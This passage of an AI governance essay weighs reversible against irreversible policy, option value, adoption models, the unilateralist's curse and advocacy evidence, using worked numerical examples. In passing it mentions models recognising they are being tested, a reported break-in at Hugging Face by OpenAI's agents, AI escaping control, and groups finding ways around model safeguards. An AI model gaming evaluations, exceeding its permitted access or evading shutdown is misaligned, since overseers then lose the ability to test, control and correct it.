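Treaties are easier to leave than to restore. The United States gave notice in December 2001 that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and its withdrawal took effect six months later. No later government has restored the treaty.

Whether an action is reversible depends as much on the time available as on the action. A law that takes a legislature four years to amend is reversible for someone planning around transformative AI in 2035 but not for someone planning around 2027.

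### Can legislators fix a weak law later?

In the review for Rethink Priorities, Dickens is not very worried about passing imperfect AI legislation, because "the law changes all the time". He points out that the first environmental protections were weak and that later ones strengthened them.

Evidence from American referendums suggests that laws tend to stay in force once passed. Since 1900, voters in American states have decided more than 800 policies by narrow margins. A century after the vote, just under 80% of the policies that barely passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that barely failed. The two groups should have been similar before the vote, so most of the gap probably comes from the vote itself. Many policies stay in place because people stop paying attention to them, whether or not a majority still wants them.

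These figures show that laws persist, but Dickens also needs weak laws to stay weak, and a law that survives for a century could be strengthened along the way. *Radical Optionality*, a LawAI essay by Winter and Bullock (2026), gives an example of a law that wasn't strengthened, the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, with which Congress tried to regulate home taping. Personal computers made the Act mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed, yet it is still part of American law. Winter and Bullock conclude that regulatory regimes are stickier than people expect and that changing course can be difficult and costly.

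AI laws can become outdated in the same way. Leicht writes in *A Moving Target* that the drafters of the EU's AI Act repeatedly targeted the technical methods of the day, and the field then moved on. He sees the same problem in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, which would have used computing power to decide which models to regulate. A year later, its thresholds would not have reliably identified the most advanced models.

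Dickens is more cautious in a separate post, *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations*. His brief literature review was inconclusive about whether weak rules lead to strong ones. Even where a strong law followed a weak one, a change in public attitudes might have caused both. The most rigorous study he knew of was a 1983 analysis of the "foot-in-the-door" effect, the idea that people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a large one. The evidence was mixed and sometimes suggested the opposite. Weak rules can also cause regulation fatigue, in which politicians feel they have already dealt with a problem.

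A weak law can be worth passing even if it causes some fatigue. Suppose a weak law does 3 units of good, a strong one would do 10, and without the weak law there is a 40% chance of getting the strong one in time. The expected value of holding out is 0.4 × 10 = 4. If the weak law passes and the chance of later replacing it with the strong one is r, the expected value is 3(1 − r) + 10r = 3 + 7r. This exceeds 4 when r is above about 14%, so passing the weak law is the better choice unless it reduces the chance of getting the strong one by roughly two thirds or more.

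But this case depends on the 3 units from the weak law itself, and a planner shouldn't count on amendments to add much if timelines are short. The federal air pollution act of 1955 mainly funded research, and Congress did not require national air quality standards until 1970. An AI law passed in 2027 might have two years to improve instead of fifteen. If the Chip Security Act passes in a form that lets exporters submit sworn statements instead of timing signals, its supporters should judge it as if that version were final.

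### Export controls and China's chip industry

Governments can reverse export controls quickly. The Trump administration dropped its predecessor's rule on model weights four months after taking office. The controls' effects on other countries can last much longer.

In the Forethought essay, Ord suggests that the American controls on chips may well have backfired by 2035. They give China a reason to build its own chip industry, and by then it will have had 13 years to get good at it. He says the White House considered this effect when drafting the controls but focused on shorter timelines. If he is right, lifting the controls in 2035 would not help, because the factories and the engineers' experience would remain.

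Dickens rejects this worry in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations*. He says export controls come closest to having benefits without drawbacks, and argues that making something harder generally does not make it easier.

That rule is a sensible starting point, but it doesn't settle the matter. Controls make foreign chips harder for Chinese companies to get, which also makes domestic chips more profitable to develop. The first effect arrives years before the second. Suppose controls do 10 units of good if transformative AI arrives in 2027 and 5 units of harm if it arrives in 2035. They break even if the probability of 2027 is one third (10 × 1/3 − 5 × 2/3 = 0), and are worth having if it is higher.

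Ord gives no data on how much the controls have sped up Chinese chip production. Some of the growth would have happened anyway, because China set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, years before the controls. The relevant measure is how far ahead of its earlier path the Chinese industry will be in 2035, which we can't work out from its total chip output.

Dropping the controls would be partly irreversible too. Once a company has shipped a hundred thousand advanced chips abroad, a later government can't recall them, even if it blocks further shipments.

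### Where the idea of option value comes from

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves it out. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, explains the argument using the example of a government that must decide whether to develop a piece of land.

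1. If the government develops the land now, it can't restore it later.
2. If it preserves the land now, it can choose again in the next period.
3. Between the two periods, it learns how much the land is worth in each state.

An analyst who replaces the uncertain future benefits with their averages will undervalue preservation, because the government won't have to act on an average. It will know the answer by then and can choose whichever use is better. In symbols, where E means the expected value:

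**option value = E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve])**

The value of being able to choose after learning the answer can't be negative, because the decision-maker can always make the choice they would have made before. It also doesn't depend on disliking risk, since a government that cared only about average outcomes would still gain by waiting.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. A company that could build a factory but could never recover the cost has something like a financial option, which gives its holder the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. Building the factory uses up the option, so a project can have a positive expected profit and still be worth postponing.

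The OECD lists three conditions that must all hold: uncertainty, irreversibility and the opportunity to learn more. Fisher stresses learning, because someone who will know no more next year gains no information by waiting.

### Waiting when there is a deadline

Transformative AI may arrive before the answer does. Suppose that an action will turn out to be worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, counted at the deadline. With probability q, the deadline comes before anyone learns which it is. The planner has three choices:

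- **Act irreversibly now.** The value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, whatever q is.
- **Wait.** If the answer comes in time, the planner acts only when it is good, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If it doesn't, the planner has done nothing and gets 0. The expected value is 6(1 − q) = 6 − 6q.
- **Act now, with the right to undo the action at a cost of 1.** The good outcome is still worth 10. In the bad outcome, the planner loses 1 if the answer comes in time and 10 if it doesn't. The expected value is 6 − 0.4 × [(1 − q) + 10q] = 5.6 − 3.6q.

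Waiting beats the irreversible action as long as q is below 2/3. The reversible action beats waiting once q is above 1/6.

| Chance that the deadline comes first (q) | Act irreversibly | Wait | Act reversibly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | **5.40** | 5.24 |
| 20% | 2 | 4.80 | **4.88** |
| 35% | 2 | 3.90 | **4.34** |
| 65% | 2 | 2.10 | **3.26** |
| 90% | 2 | 0.60 | **2.36** |

These rows match forecasts described earlier. Kokotajlo's spring forecast gave a 10% chance of expert-level AI within a year, so someone who used it and expected an answer in that time should have waited. With Ord's 20% chance of transformative AI within five years, waiting and acting reversibly are almost equally good for a question that takes five years to answer. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance of expert-level AI before 2028. On that forecast, someone who won't have an answer until the end of 2027 should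 clearly act reversibly, though waiting is still better than an irreversible commitment.

Short timelines therefore weaken the case for waiting and strengthen the case for acting reversibly, but they don't justify an action that the planner thinks is more likely to hurt than help. If the probabilities are swapped, so that the action has only a 40% chance of being good, acting irreversibly is worth −2 at every value of q. Waiting is worth 4 − 4q, which never falls below zero. The reversible version is worth 3.4 − 5.4q, which is always less than waiting.

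The value of a reversible action also depends on the loss from undoing it. If that loss were 5 instead of 1, the action would beat waiting only when q was above one half. If it were 10, undoing would save nothing, so the action would be no better than an irreversible one.

This example also shows why a positive option value is not always a reason to wait. In *What's the Option?*, Traeger (2013) shows that the environmental and business versions of option value differ, although Fisher had argued that they are equivalent. The environmental version measures what learning adds for someone who has already decided to postpone. Someone who postponed but learned nothing would get 2 − 2q, so learning adds (6 − 6q) − (2 − 2q) = 4 − 4q. The business version, from Dixit and Pindyck, measures what the right to postpone adds to the best now-or-never choice. At q = 0.7, the first is 1.2 and the second is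 zero. A planner who waited because of the 1.2 would get 1.8 instead of the 2 from acting immediately. Traeger's rule avoids this mistake by comparing the total value of waiting with the total value of acting.

### Will the answer come in time?

If Ord is right that the uncertainty about AI timelines won't clear in time, q is close to 1 for any question whose answer depends on the arrival date. Waiting is then worth almost nothing, as he says, but so is the ability to undo an action, because nobody learns in time to use it. At q = 1, the reversible and irreversible actions are both worth 2. His premise therefore supports acting on present evidence, but gives little support to taking a gamble in the hope of correcting it later.

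The premise is about when transformative AI will arrive, but many other questions can be answered sooner. A funder can find out within months whether companies will send useful incident reports, and an engineer can test whether a chip responds to a location check without knowing whether transformative AI is two years away or twenty. Other questions, such as whether a method for controlling today's models will work on much more capable ones, may stay open until those models exist. It would therefore be a mistake to apply one pessimistic q to every action on a list.

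Most evidence is also inconclusive. Suppose the planner will get a signal that is right 80% of the time. A planner who acts only on a good signal then gains 0.48 × 10 and loses 0.08 × 10, for a total of 4 instead of 6. Waiting is worth 4 − 4q, and beats the irreversible action only while q is below one half. Weak evidence therefore weakens the case for waiting over acting irreversibly, much as a nearer deadline does. It barely affects the choice between waiting and acting reversibly, where the threshold moves from 17% to 18%.

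### Doing nothing can be irreversible too

So far, we have assumed that a planner who waits loses only the chance to act. In practice, irreversible changes can happen during the wait. While a government considers security rules, for example, a thief may copy a model's weights, and rules adopted later cannot undo the theft.

Economists studying climate policy faced this problem in the 1990s. *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) identified two opposing effects when people expect to learn more. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time, which is a reason to emit less now. But money spent on pollution controls is hard to recover if the danger turns out to be small, which is a reason to spend less now. Option value favours whichever course leaves more choices open, which could mean either caution or delay, and people can disagree about which one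 does.

Opponents of AI regulation point out that a new agency would be hard to abolish, while supporters point out that a released model would be impossible to recall. Both describe a real irreversible loss, but neither side has shown that the loss it describes is the larger one.

Suppose that waiting in the earlier example also allowed a permanent loss of 3 units. Waiting would then be worth 3 − 6q. It would beat the irreversible action only if q were below 1/6, and the reversible action would be better than waiting at every value of q. If the permanent loss were just 1 unit, waiting would beat the irreversible action for q up to 1/2. Anyone who recommends waiting should therefore estimate the permanent losses it would allow as carefully as the harm the action might do.

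### Models of when to adopt AI

Economists have applied the same reasoning to AI adoption and reached opposite conclusions, depending on how they think people learn about its harms.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) assume that society learns about the risk of disaster as time passes, regardless of how many industries use the technology. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. If a disaster does happen, some industries that have adopted the technology can't stop using it. An industry should adopt only if its yearly gain is larger than the yearly chance that a disaster happens and it can't stop, multiplied by the loss it would then cause.

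Suppose adopting a technology would benefit an industry by 2 units a year, but there is a 50% chance that the technology is disastrous. If it is, the disaster has about a 10% chance of appearing each year, and a 40% chance of leaving the industry unable to switch back. The yearly chance of being unable to switch back is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 2%, so the industry should adopt the technology only if the resulting loss would be less than 100 units. After ten years without a disaster, the 50% falls to about 27%, and the limit rises to roughly 186 units. The best policy is therefore to start with the industries where the potential harm is smallest and extend use as confidence in the technology grows.

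Acemoglu and Lensman also found that faster improvement in a technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and a short delay gives up little compared with a very large future benefit. In the published version, *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), this holds only when the damage is large and grows with productivity. In the working paper, the effect can also reverse in the early years, because a technology that improves faster sooner becomes more useful than the old one. Someone who expects transformative AI within a couple of years therefore shouldn't rely heavily on this result.

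Gans (2024) replaces one assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. In his model, people discover harms only by using AI, and wider use reveals them sooner, so they learn nothing by delaying. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods and, if it is harmful, damage of 3 in each. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile if the chance of harm, µ, is below one third. If people learn by using AI and can stop afterwards, full adoption has an expected value of (1 − 3µ) + (1 − µ) = 2 − 4µ, which is positive if µ is below 50%. If they can't stop, immediate full adoption is best only if µ is at most 20%, and a smaller rollout is best for somewhat higher risks.

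The general formula for the reversible case in Gans's January 2024 manuscript has a sign error. With these numbers and both periods weighted equally, the printed formula would make full adoption optimal even if harm were certain. The equation just above it gives the correct answer of 50%, and his conclusion that learning by use can justify faster adoption still holds.

Neither assumption is right for every danger. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether a model helps with cyberattacks, but not how it affects employment. Gans had in mind harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which a society can notice and respond to. Learning by use is dangerous if the first clear sign of harm is an AI that nobody can switch off.

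Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. In their model, a company decides how far to scale up an irreversible technology, and may know more about its dangers than the regulator does. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result by capping how much the technology can grow in each period and revising the cap as evidence arrives. The company may go slower than the cap, and if it does so because of private information, its caution also benefits the public. When the number of possible technology levels is finite, this is the only rule that provides that guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to abandon it partway through.

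The proof assumes that the company loses whenever society does, even if it loses less, so it doesn't cover a company that could profit while everyone else was harmed. It also assumes that the regulator can measure the scale of the technology and enforce the cap, which no government can yet do for AI. Still, the result supports raising the cap in steps rather than choosing between no restriction and a permanent ban.

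### Designs that keep a choice open

Whoever drafts an action can often make it easier to undo. The most familiar way is to start with a pilot scheme, which can also be a cheap test of a larger project. In the model of corporate AI adoption in *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), piloting and waiting both keep the later decision open, but only piloting teaches an organisation how to use the technology. The paper also draws on earlier research to caution that a staged decision is a real option only if there is a credible right to continue, a limit on the losses and a genuine decision at the end.

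A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. This keeps old laws from staying in place through inattention, because the law ends if legislators do nothing. But renewal can become routine. The Patriot Act of 2001 set 16 surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005, and in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. Useful laws can also lapse by accident. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about attacks, lapsed for six weeks in autumn 2025 because Congress had not renewed it in time. Sunset clauses are therefore better suited to restrictions that might prove unnecessary than to protections that people rely on every day. If transformative AI arrives in two years, a five-year clause will be of little use for either.

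An if-then commitment specifies a warning sign and the response to it in advance. For example, a developer might promise to stop training larger models if a model can carry out a serious cyberattack alone, and to resume only when the developer's security reaches a specified level. People who disagree about whether the warning sign will ever appear can still agree on the response, since the commitment requires little if the sign never appears.

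Dickens observes that companies have edited their safety policies to remove requirements they failed to meet. He would like the law to make published policies binding, though he acknowledges in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations* that companies might respond by publishing policies that promise almost nothing. He adds that tests for dangerous abilities stop working when a model recognises that it is being tested. Even an honest commitment can fail because of timing. If better security takes 18 months to build and a model goes from the warning sign to real danger in six, the protection arrives a year late. The developer would need an earlier warning sign or would have to start building before the sign appeared.

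Winter and Bullock want governments to build the capacity to regulate before they decide whether to use it. They call this radical optionality. Governments would avoid heavy restrictions for now, but would protect whistleblowers, hire technical experts and require companies to report more information. Recruiting experts and setting up secure testing take years, so a government that waits for unmistakable danger will probably start too late.

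In the worked example, this kind of preparation lowers q, if q also covers the time needed to respond to an answer. If a government is so slow that q is 50%, waiting is worth 3 units. If trained staff and ready legal powers reduce q to 20%, waiting is worth 4.8 units. The preparation is therefore worth 1.8 units, even though it restricts nobody and even if the government never has to act.

Winter and Bullock conclude that governments should be willing to spend almost unlimited money, effort and political capital on such measures, even for a 5% chance of success. This is more convincing for money than for effort or political capital. A government with 20 AI experts can't assign all of them to every worthwhile project, and a legislature that spends its session on reporting rules may have no time for security.

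The same approach could apply to a pause in AI development. Winter and Bullock oppose a moratorium, while Dickens thinks a moratorium on the most advanced AI is the best way to prevent extinction. All three want governments to know much more about what AI developers are doing, and Dickens says regulators will need to monitor developers or their hardware before a global ban is possible. To stop a training run, an official would also need legal authority, a technical means of shutting down a large cluster and staff who had rehearsed the shutdown. The shutdown mechanism, which was on Muehlhauser's 2023 list, would have to be very secure, since an attacker who gained control of it could switch off the data centres.

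A government that has the power to pause may not use it well. Bullock (2026) accepts that libertarians may expect agencies to imagine problems that justify using it. On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The commission has done much of the country's technology regulation, and a reader of Bullock's article thought the ruling would make it very difficult to build an expert staff there. A bill that creates a power to pause could partly answer both objections by specifying who may use it, what evidence they need, and how many days a pause can last without approval from Congress.

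## Actions that may do harm, and who should decide

A power to pause AI development could prevent a catastrophe, but it could also hold back careful developers while others carry on, or give whoever holds it control over a whole industry. People who agree on the wording of a bill to create such a power may still disagree about whether its expected value is positive or negative.

An action that may do harm can't be ranked by its benefits alone. Take a publicity campaign with a 60% chance of doing 20 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 25 units of harm. Its expected benefit is 12 units, but its expected value is 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 25 = 2. A security drill that reliably does 5 units of good should rank above it. If the chance of harm were 45%, the campaign's expected value would be −0.25, and it shouldn't be on the list.

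The usual criteria of importance, tractability and neglectedness don't identify actions that may do harm. A little effort changes a lot on a problem that meets all three, so an action that pushes in the wrong direction does more damage there than elsewhere. The scale that Gekker and colleagues used allows for harm, but it takes ten of the lowest ratings, at −10 each, to cancel out one top rating.

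### How a good idea does harm

The most familiar danger is that advocacy will turn the public against a cause, especially if someone connected with it threatens violence. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes how OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat by an activist from the group Stop AI. Stop AI and another group, PauseAI, condemned violence, but the incident raised doubts about building a mass movement.

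Warning people about AI can also encourage them to build it. Campos (2022), in *AGI timelines in governance*, argued that it is hard to explain why AI is dangerous without explaining why it is powerful, so public alarm might persuade governments to join the race. He thought this applied only while governments knew little about advanced AI, which is no longer true of the United States or China. Dickens believes the damage has already happened, because people heard that AI was a big deal and decided to start a company or to race China.

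Rules can slow careful developers more than careless ones. If a careful company is nine months ahead of a careless one, a rule that delays only the careful company, by a year, leaves it three months behind. Dickens thinks global agreements can avoid this and therefore prefers them to national rules.

Some safety measures concentrate power. If only three companies can afford to meet the conditions of a licence, those companies and the officials who license them will control the most advanced AI.

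Finally, an action can use up goodwill that other groups depend on. A nonprofit that gives a legislator exaggerated evidence makes the next nonprofit's meeting harder. Because most of this harm falls on others, a group deciding whether to act can easily leave it out of its assessment.

### The unilateralist's curse

Harmful actions can happen too often even if everyone means well and nobody is biased. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe situations where several actors can each take an action alone and each judges its value with some error. If they all follow their own judgement, the most optimistic one decides for everybody. Armstrong points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) that the winner of an auction may similarly have paid too much, because every other bidder thought the item was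 worth less.

One historical example is Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many people could have done so, but it took only one person who thought a few rabbits could do little harm.

In the formal model, an action has a true value V, and each of N actors sees V plus a random error. If F(x) is the probability that an error is below x, then:

**chance that someone acts = 1 − F(−V)^N**

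If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and the action is harmful, with V = −1, a single actor will mistake it for a good one about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one actor makes this mistake is 58% with five actors and 82% with ten.

A simpler version shows what different decision rules would do. Five research groups have each found the same way to bypass a model's safeguards, and each must decide whether to publish it. Publication is equally likely to do 10 units of good or 10 units of harm. Each group has an 80% chance of judging correctly which it will do, and the groups' errors are independent.

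| Rule | Chance of publication if good | Chance of publication if harmful | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any group may publish | 99.97% | 67% | 1.6 |
| One chosen group decides | 80% | 20% | 3.0 |
| Two groups must agree | 99% | 26% | 3.7 |
| Three must agree (a majority) | 94% | 6% | 4.4 |
| All five must agree | 33% | 0.03% | 1.6 |

Giving every group a veto prevents nearly all the harm but blocks two thirds of the good publications, which makes it exactly as bad as letting any group publish. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, because the most pessimistic actor decides for everybody, as when one permanent member of the UN Security Council vetoes a resolution.

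The best rule depends on the stakes. If a harmful publication did 50 units of damage instead of 10, requiring four groups to agree would be slightly better than requiring a majority (3.5 against 3.3). Groups that read the same reports tend to make the same mistakes, which weakens the curse but makes a vote less informative. If all five groups always agreed, every rule in the table would give 3.0.

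### Remedies and what they cost

The first remedy is for the actors to share their evidence and reasoning. This is often enough, but they may not know who the others are, and may still disagree afterwards. When the dispute is about publishing a dangerous finding, sharing the evidence may itself cause the harm.

Actors who can't talk to one another can instead require a higher estimate of an action's value before they act. Each should ask how good the action would look if everyone else had decided against it, because only then does their own decision make a difference. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the thresholds for a case where the true values of possible actions average zero, and both the values and the errors in estimating them have a standard deviation of 1. Each actor should act only if its estimate is above 0.54 when there are two actors, or above 1 when there are four.

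*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* extends this reasoning to what an actor can infer from others' inaction. An actor who sees that nobody else has acted may infer that the others think the action is bad, and so hold back too. But if everyone holds back for that reason, their inaction is no evidence of what they think. The solution is for each actor who favours the action to take it only some of the time, or about 15% of the time if there are 15 actors who are each right 75% of the time. By the post's equations, this lowers the chance that a harmful action goes ahead from 99% to 43%, but it also blocks a good action 18% of the time. Talking to the others and taking a majority vote is clearly better than acting at random, since the vote would be wrong in either direction less than 2% of the time.

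The third remedy is to keep your opinion but let someone else decide. That could mean following existing laws and customs, holding a vote, or acting only if you think a majority would agree. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety together, and the pause held until a conference in February 1975 produced guidelines.

Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote among those able to act may leave out people who rejected the idea early and so never developed the ability. It may also leave out millions of people the action would affect.

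### Unclaimed items on public lists

An item on a hit list may be unclaimed because nobody noticed it, or because several competent people examined it and decided against it. Readers can't tell which, since people rarely publish their reasons for not starting a project.

Even a few hidden rejections should change a reader's mind. Suppose a reader whose judgement is right 80% of the time starts with no opinion, examines an item and concludes that it would do good. There is then an 80% chance that the item is good. Learning that one equally reliable person independently rejected it should lower this to 50%, and a second such rejection should lower it to 20%.

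Publication also increases the number of people who might act. If each reader able to act has a 20% chance of mistaking a harmful item for a good one, the chance that at least one does so is 67% with five such readers and 99% with twenty. The person who volunteers is likely to be among the most optimistic about the item. Austin Chen's list of sixteen schemes leaves readers to work out which ones are foolish.

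The curse applies mainly to items that one group can carry out alone, such as publishing a finding, releasing a tool or starting a campaign. A federal law needs the agreement of many people, so the greater danger is that one of them blocks a good bill. For items that one group can carry out, a compiler can print the best objection beside each one and name anyone who considered the action and declined. The compiler can also ask volunteers to consult four informed outsiders, including a likely critic, and to go ahead only if at least two agree, which makes a majority of five with the volunteer's own vote. The volunteer would replace anyone who hasn't answered within two weeks, so that no one could block the action by not answering.

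### The case for taking more risks

People who defy the majority have sometimes done a lot of good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly favour conformity, a point that *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes. But Bostrom and colleagues add that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independent action.

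The better decision rule depends heavily on what share of possible actions are good. In the example of the five groups, letting any group act alone is better than a majority vote if more than about 91% of possible actions are good. If a harmful action does five times as much damage as a good one does good, that threshold rises to 98%.

Campos thinks short timelines call for taking more risk. He gives a 75% chance that the best strategies will have more variance, meaning a wider spread of possible results, if human-level AI arrives before 2030. People would have less time to explore their options and couldn't wait for slower, safer plans to work. In a reply to readers, he said that people in AI governance tend to be too risk-averse. Their caution is useful in daily work but discourages many actions that would be valuable on short timelines. For example, a funder might turn down a fairly good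 project and wait a couple of years for better founders. Waiting is sensible in most fields, but in AI there may not be enough time.

The project in this example might achieve little, which is a different risk from doing damage. A funder hoping for one success can back ten projects that will each probably fail, because the failures cost only money. If the failures also do harm, the funder has to subtract that harm from the benefit of the success.

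Variance helps when only a large improvement would be enough, but it has no value in itself to someone who wants the highest expected value. Suppose that avoiding disaster takes 10 units of progress. A safe plan adds 4 units for certain, while a risky plan has a 30% chance of adding 12 and a 70% chance of losing 10. The risky plan loses 3.4 units on average, but it is the only one that can avoid disaster, so a planner who expects no progress from anyone else should choose it. If other people's work will add 7 units, however, the safe plan is certain to succeed and the risky one still has only a 30% chance. The argument for variance therefore depends at least as much on pessimism about other people's efforts as on short timelines.

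One reader objected that bets on variance appeal mainly to people who are overconfident about when AI will arrive, because the damage remains if it arrives later. Campos expected AI fairly soon, but agreed that large funders should hedge by planning for the whole range of dates.

### Does advocacy backfire?

Dickens considers backlash a real risk but thinks many people overstate it. No one can get a policy passed without advocating for it, and he finds that critics usually oppose advocacy altogether instead of suggesting a safer time. His main evidence is about protests, an especially controversial form of advocacy. He reasons that if peaceful protests don't backfire, milder methods probably don't either, though he acknowledges having no direct evidence for this step.

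Dickens reviewed that evidence in *Do protests work?*, which began as a check on a report by the research group Social Change Lab. A commenter on *Protest movements*, a post about the group's work, had complained that it judged the strength of evidence by counting supportive studies. By that standard, even a useless tactic would look effective if enough people studied it. Dickens kept only five natural experiments, most of which used rain. Rain keeps some people from protesting, and unexpected rain falls roughly at random, so researchers can compare places where it rained on the day of a protest with places that stayed dry.

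| Protests | Outcome | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tea Party, 2009 | Republican vote share | +1.55 points |
| Women's March, 2017 | Vote share of female candidates | +2.48 points |
| Earth Day, 1970 | Support for environmental protection in surveys | +0.90 points |
| Black Lives Matter, 2020 | Democratic vote share | +2.7 points |
| Violent protests, 1960s | Democratic share of the white vote | −5.56 points |

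Dickens rejected the Black Lives Matter result because it failed a placebo test. Rain about a month before the protests seemed to affect the vote almost as much as rain during them, so something else may explain the result. The Tea Party study passed a much tougher version of the test, which used 627 other dates.

Pooling the other three peaceful cases gave an average gain of 1.59 points. This figure mixes votes with survey answers, and it may be too high if researchers tend not to publish studies that find nothing. When Dickens added a hypothetical null result for each real result, the gain fell to 0.80. He put the chance that protests work in certain contexts at 90%. He disclosed that he had not fixed his methods in advance, and that he had donated to PauseAI US, which organises protests.

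A broader study, Gethin and Pons's *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests* (2024), supports him on backlash but not on effectiveness. It examined 14 waves of American protest between 2017 and 2022, comparing opinion before and after each wave and between places with more and fewer protests. Only the Black Lives Matter protests after George Floyd's death had a clear political effect. Protests generally caused no backlash unless they became violent. In the first version of the paper, *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States*, online interest returned to normal within two weeks. Even the 2017 Women's March, with more than four million participants, had no consistent effect on attitudes. That version also cites studies from other settings that found a backlash, so peaceful protest isn't always safe.

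AI protests are far smaller than any in Dickens's review. Dozens of people marched on OpenAI and Anthropic in September, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026). A Pause AI UK march in London drew hundreds, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. Marches of this size probably barely shift public opinion in either direction, unless one turns violent.

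Advocates of safety rules already have some public support. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely American voters in which majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards and 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The institute has its own position on AI policy, and people can support an off switch without supporting a pause.

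The message may matter more than the choice between protest and briefing. Dickens wants advocates to stress extinction and the danger of AI that escapes human control, because a listener who believes AI is dangerous no matter who builds it has less reason to race. But that message may not move many people. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a randomised trial by Social Change Lab with 3,467 British adults, in which extinction scored lowest of the harms tested for making people willing to act, at 14 out of 100. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one sequence worked with both conservatives and liberals in focus groups this summer. It started with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then covered the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and ended with future catastrophes.

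None of these tests measured the harm that Dickens himself thinks past advocacy caused, when a few listeners responded to the warning by building AI faster. A poll of the general public would miss such listeners, since a handful of founders, investors and officials can do this harm. An advocacy group could try its message on people in these roles first, and ask what they would do next as well as whether they were persuaded.

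## Ranking when the probabilities are disputed

People may agree that an action is safe and agree on how much good it would do in each timeline scenario, but still disagree about how likely the scenarios are. They can average their forecasts and maximise expected value, or use a rule that doesn't need a forecast.

Suppose a foundation can afford either of two actions, but not both. The fast one is a rehearsed plan for containing a stolen model. The slow one is an institute that trains treaty negotiators and inspectors. The foundation could also divide its money equally between them, and we assume for now that half the money does half the good.

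| | Value if timelines are short | Value if timelines are long | Expected value at a 30% chance of short timelines | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast action | 10 | 4 | 5.8 | 12 |
| Slow action | 0 | 16 | 11.2 | 10 |
| Even split | 5 | 10 | 8.5 | 6 |

Regret is the gap between what an action achieves in a scenario and what the best action would have achieved. If timelines are long, the fast action does 4 units of good and the slow one does 16, so the fast action's regret is 12.

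Four common rules lead to different choices:

- Averaging the forecasts and maximising expected value favours the slow action, if the average is 30%.
- Minimising the largest regret favours the split.
- Requiring an acceptable result in every scenario also favours the split, if "acceptable" means at least 5 units.
- Starting with "no-regret" actions, meaning whatever is worth doing in all scenarios, rules out only the slow action, which achieves nothing if timelines are short.

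Before choosing a rule, the foundation should check whether its dispute affects the decision. The two actions have equal expected value when the chance of short timelines is 12 ÷ 22, or about 55%. If one adviser says 10% and another says 50%, both should prefer the slow action. If they say 20% and 80%, the average is 50%, and the slow action's expected value is only slightly higher, at 8 to 7. Giving the second adviser 58% of the weight would reverse the order. Current forecasts allow this kind of dispute, since the 35–65% range that Lifland and colleagues gave for expert-level AI before 2028 includes the break-even point.

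### Minimising regret

Toby Ord thinks many people choose the wrong projects because they fear regret. In 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, he imagines spending three and a half years on a book and seeing transformative AI arrive while the publisher is typesetting it. He says he would feel terrible, but the decision to write the book wouldn't have been a mistake. He adds that no textbook on rationality contains the advice to decide by whether you might end up feeling like a "chump".

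The formal rule is fairer than worrying only about finishing late, because it counts both ways of being wrong about timelines. Someone with only that worry will choose the fast action, but the fast action has the larger maximum regret in the table, because if timelines are long, there would have been time for a treaty that nobody prepared. Ord makes a similar point about what we could lose by neglecting slow work.

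His objection does apply to the formal rule in another way, because the rule leaves out probabilities even when people agree on them. If everyone put the chance of short timelines at 1%, the rule would still rank the split (expected value about 10) above the slow action (nearly 16).

Regret rankings can also change when someone adds an option that ranks last. Suppose the foundation can't split its money, so that the slow action has the smallest maximum regret, at 10. A consultant then proposes a third action worth 14 if timelines are short and nothing if they are long. The slow action's maximum regret rises to 14, while the fast action's stays at 12, so the fast action now comes first. The third action changes the order of the other two even though it has a maximum regret of 16 and the lowest expected value of the three. Anyone who controls which options are compared could use this to manipulate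 the ranking.

### Robust decision making

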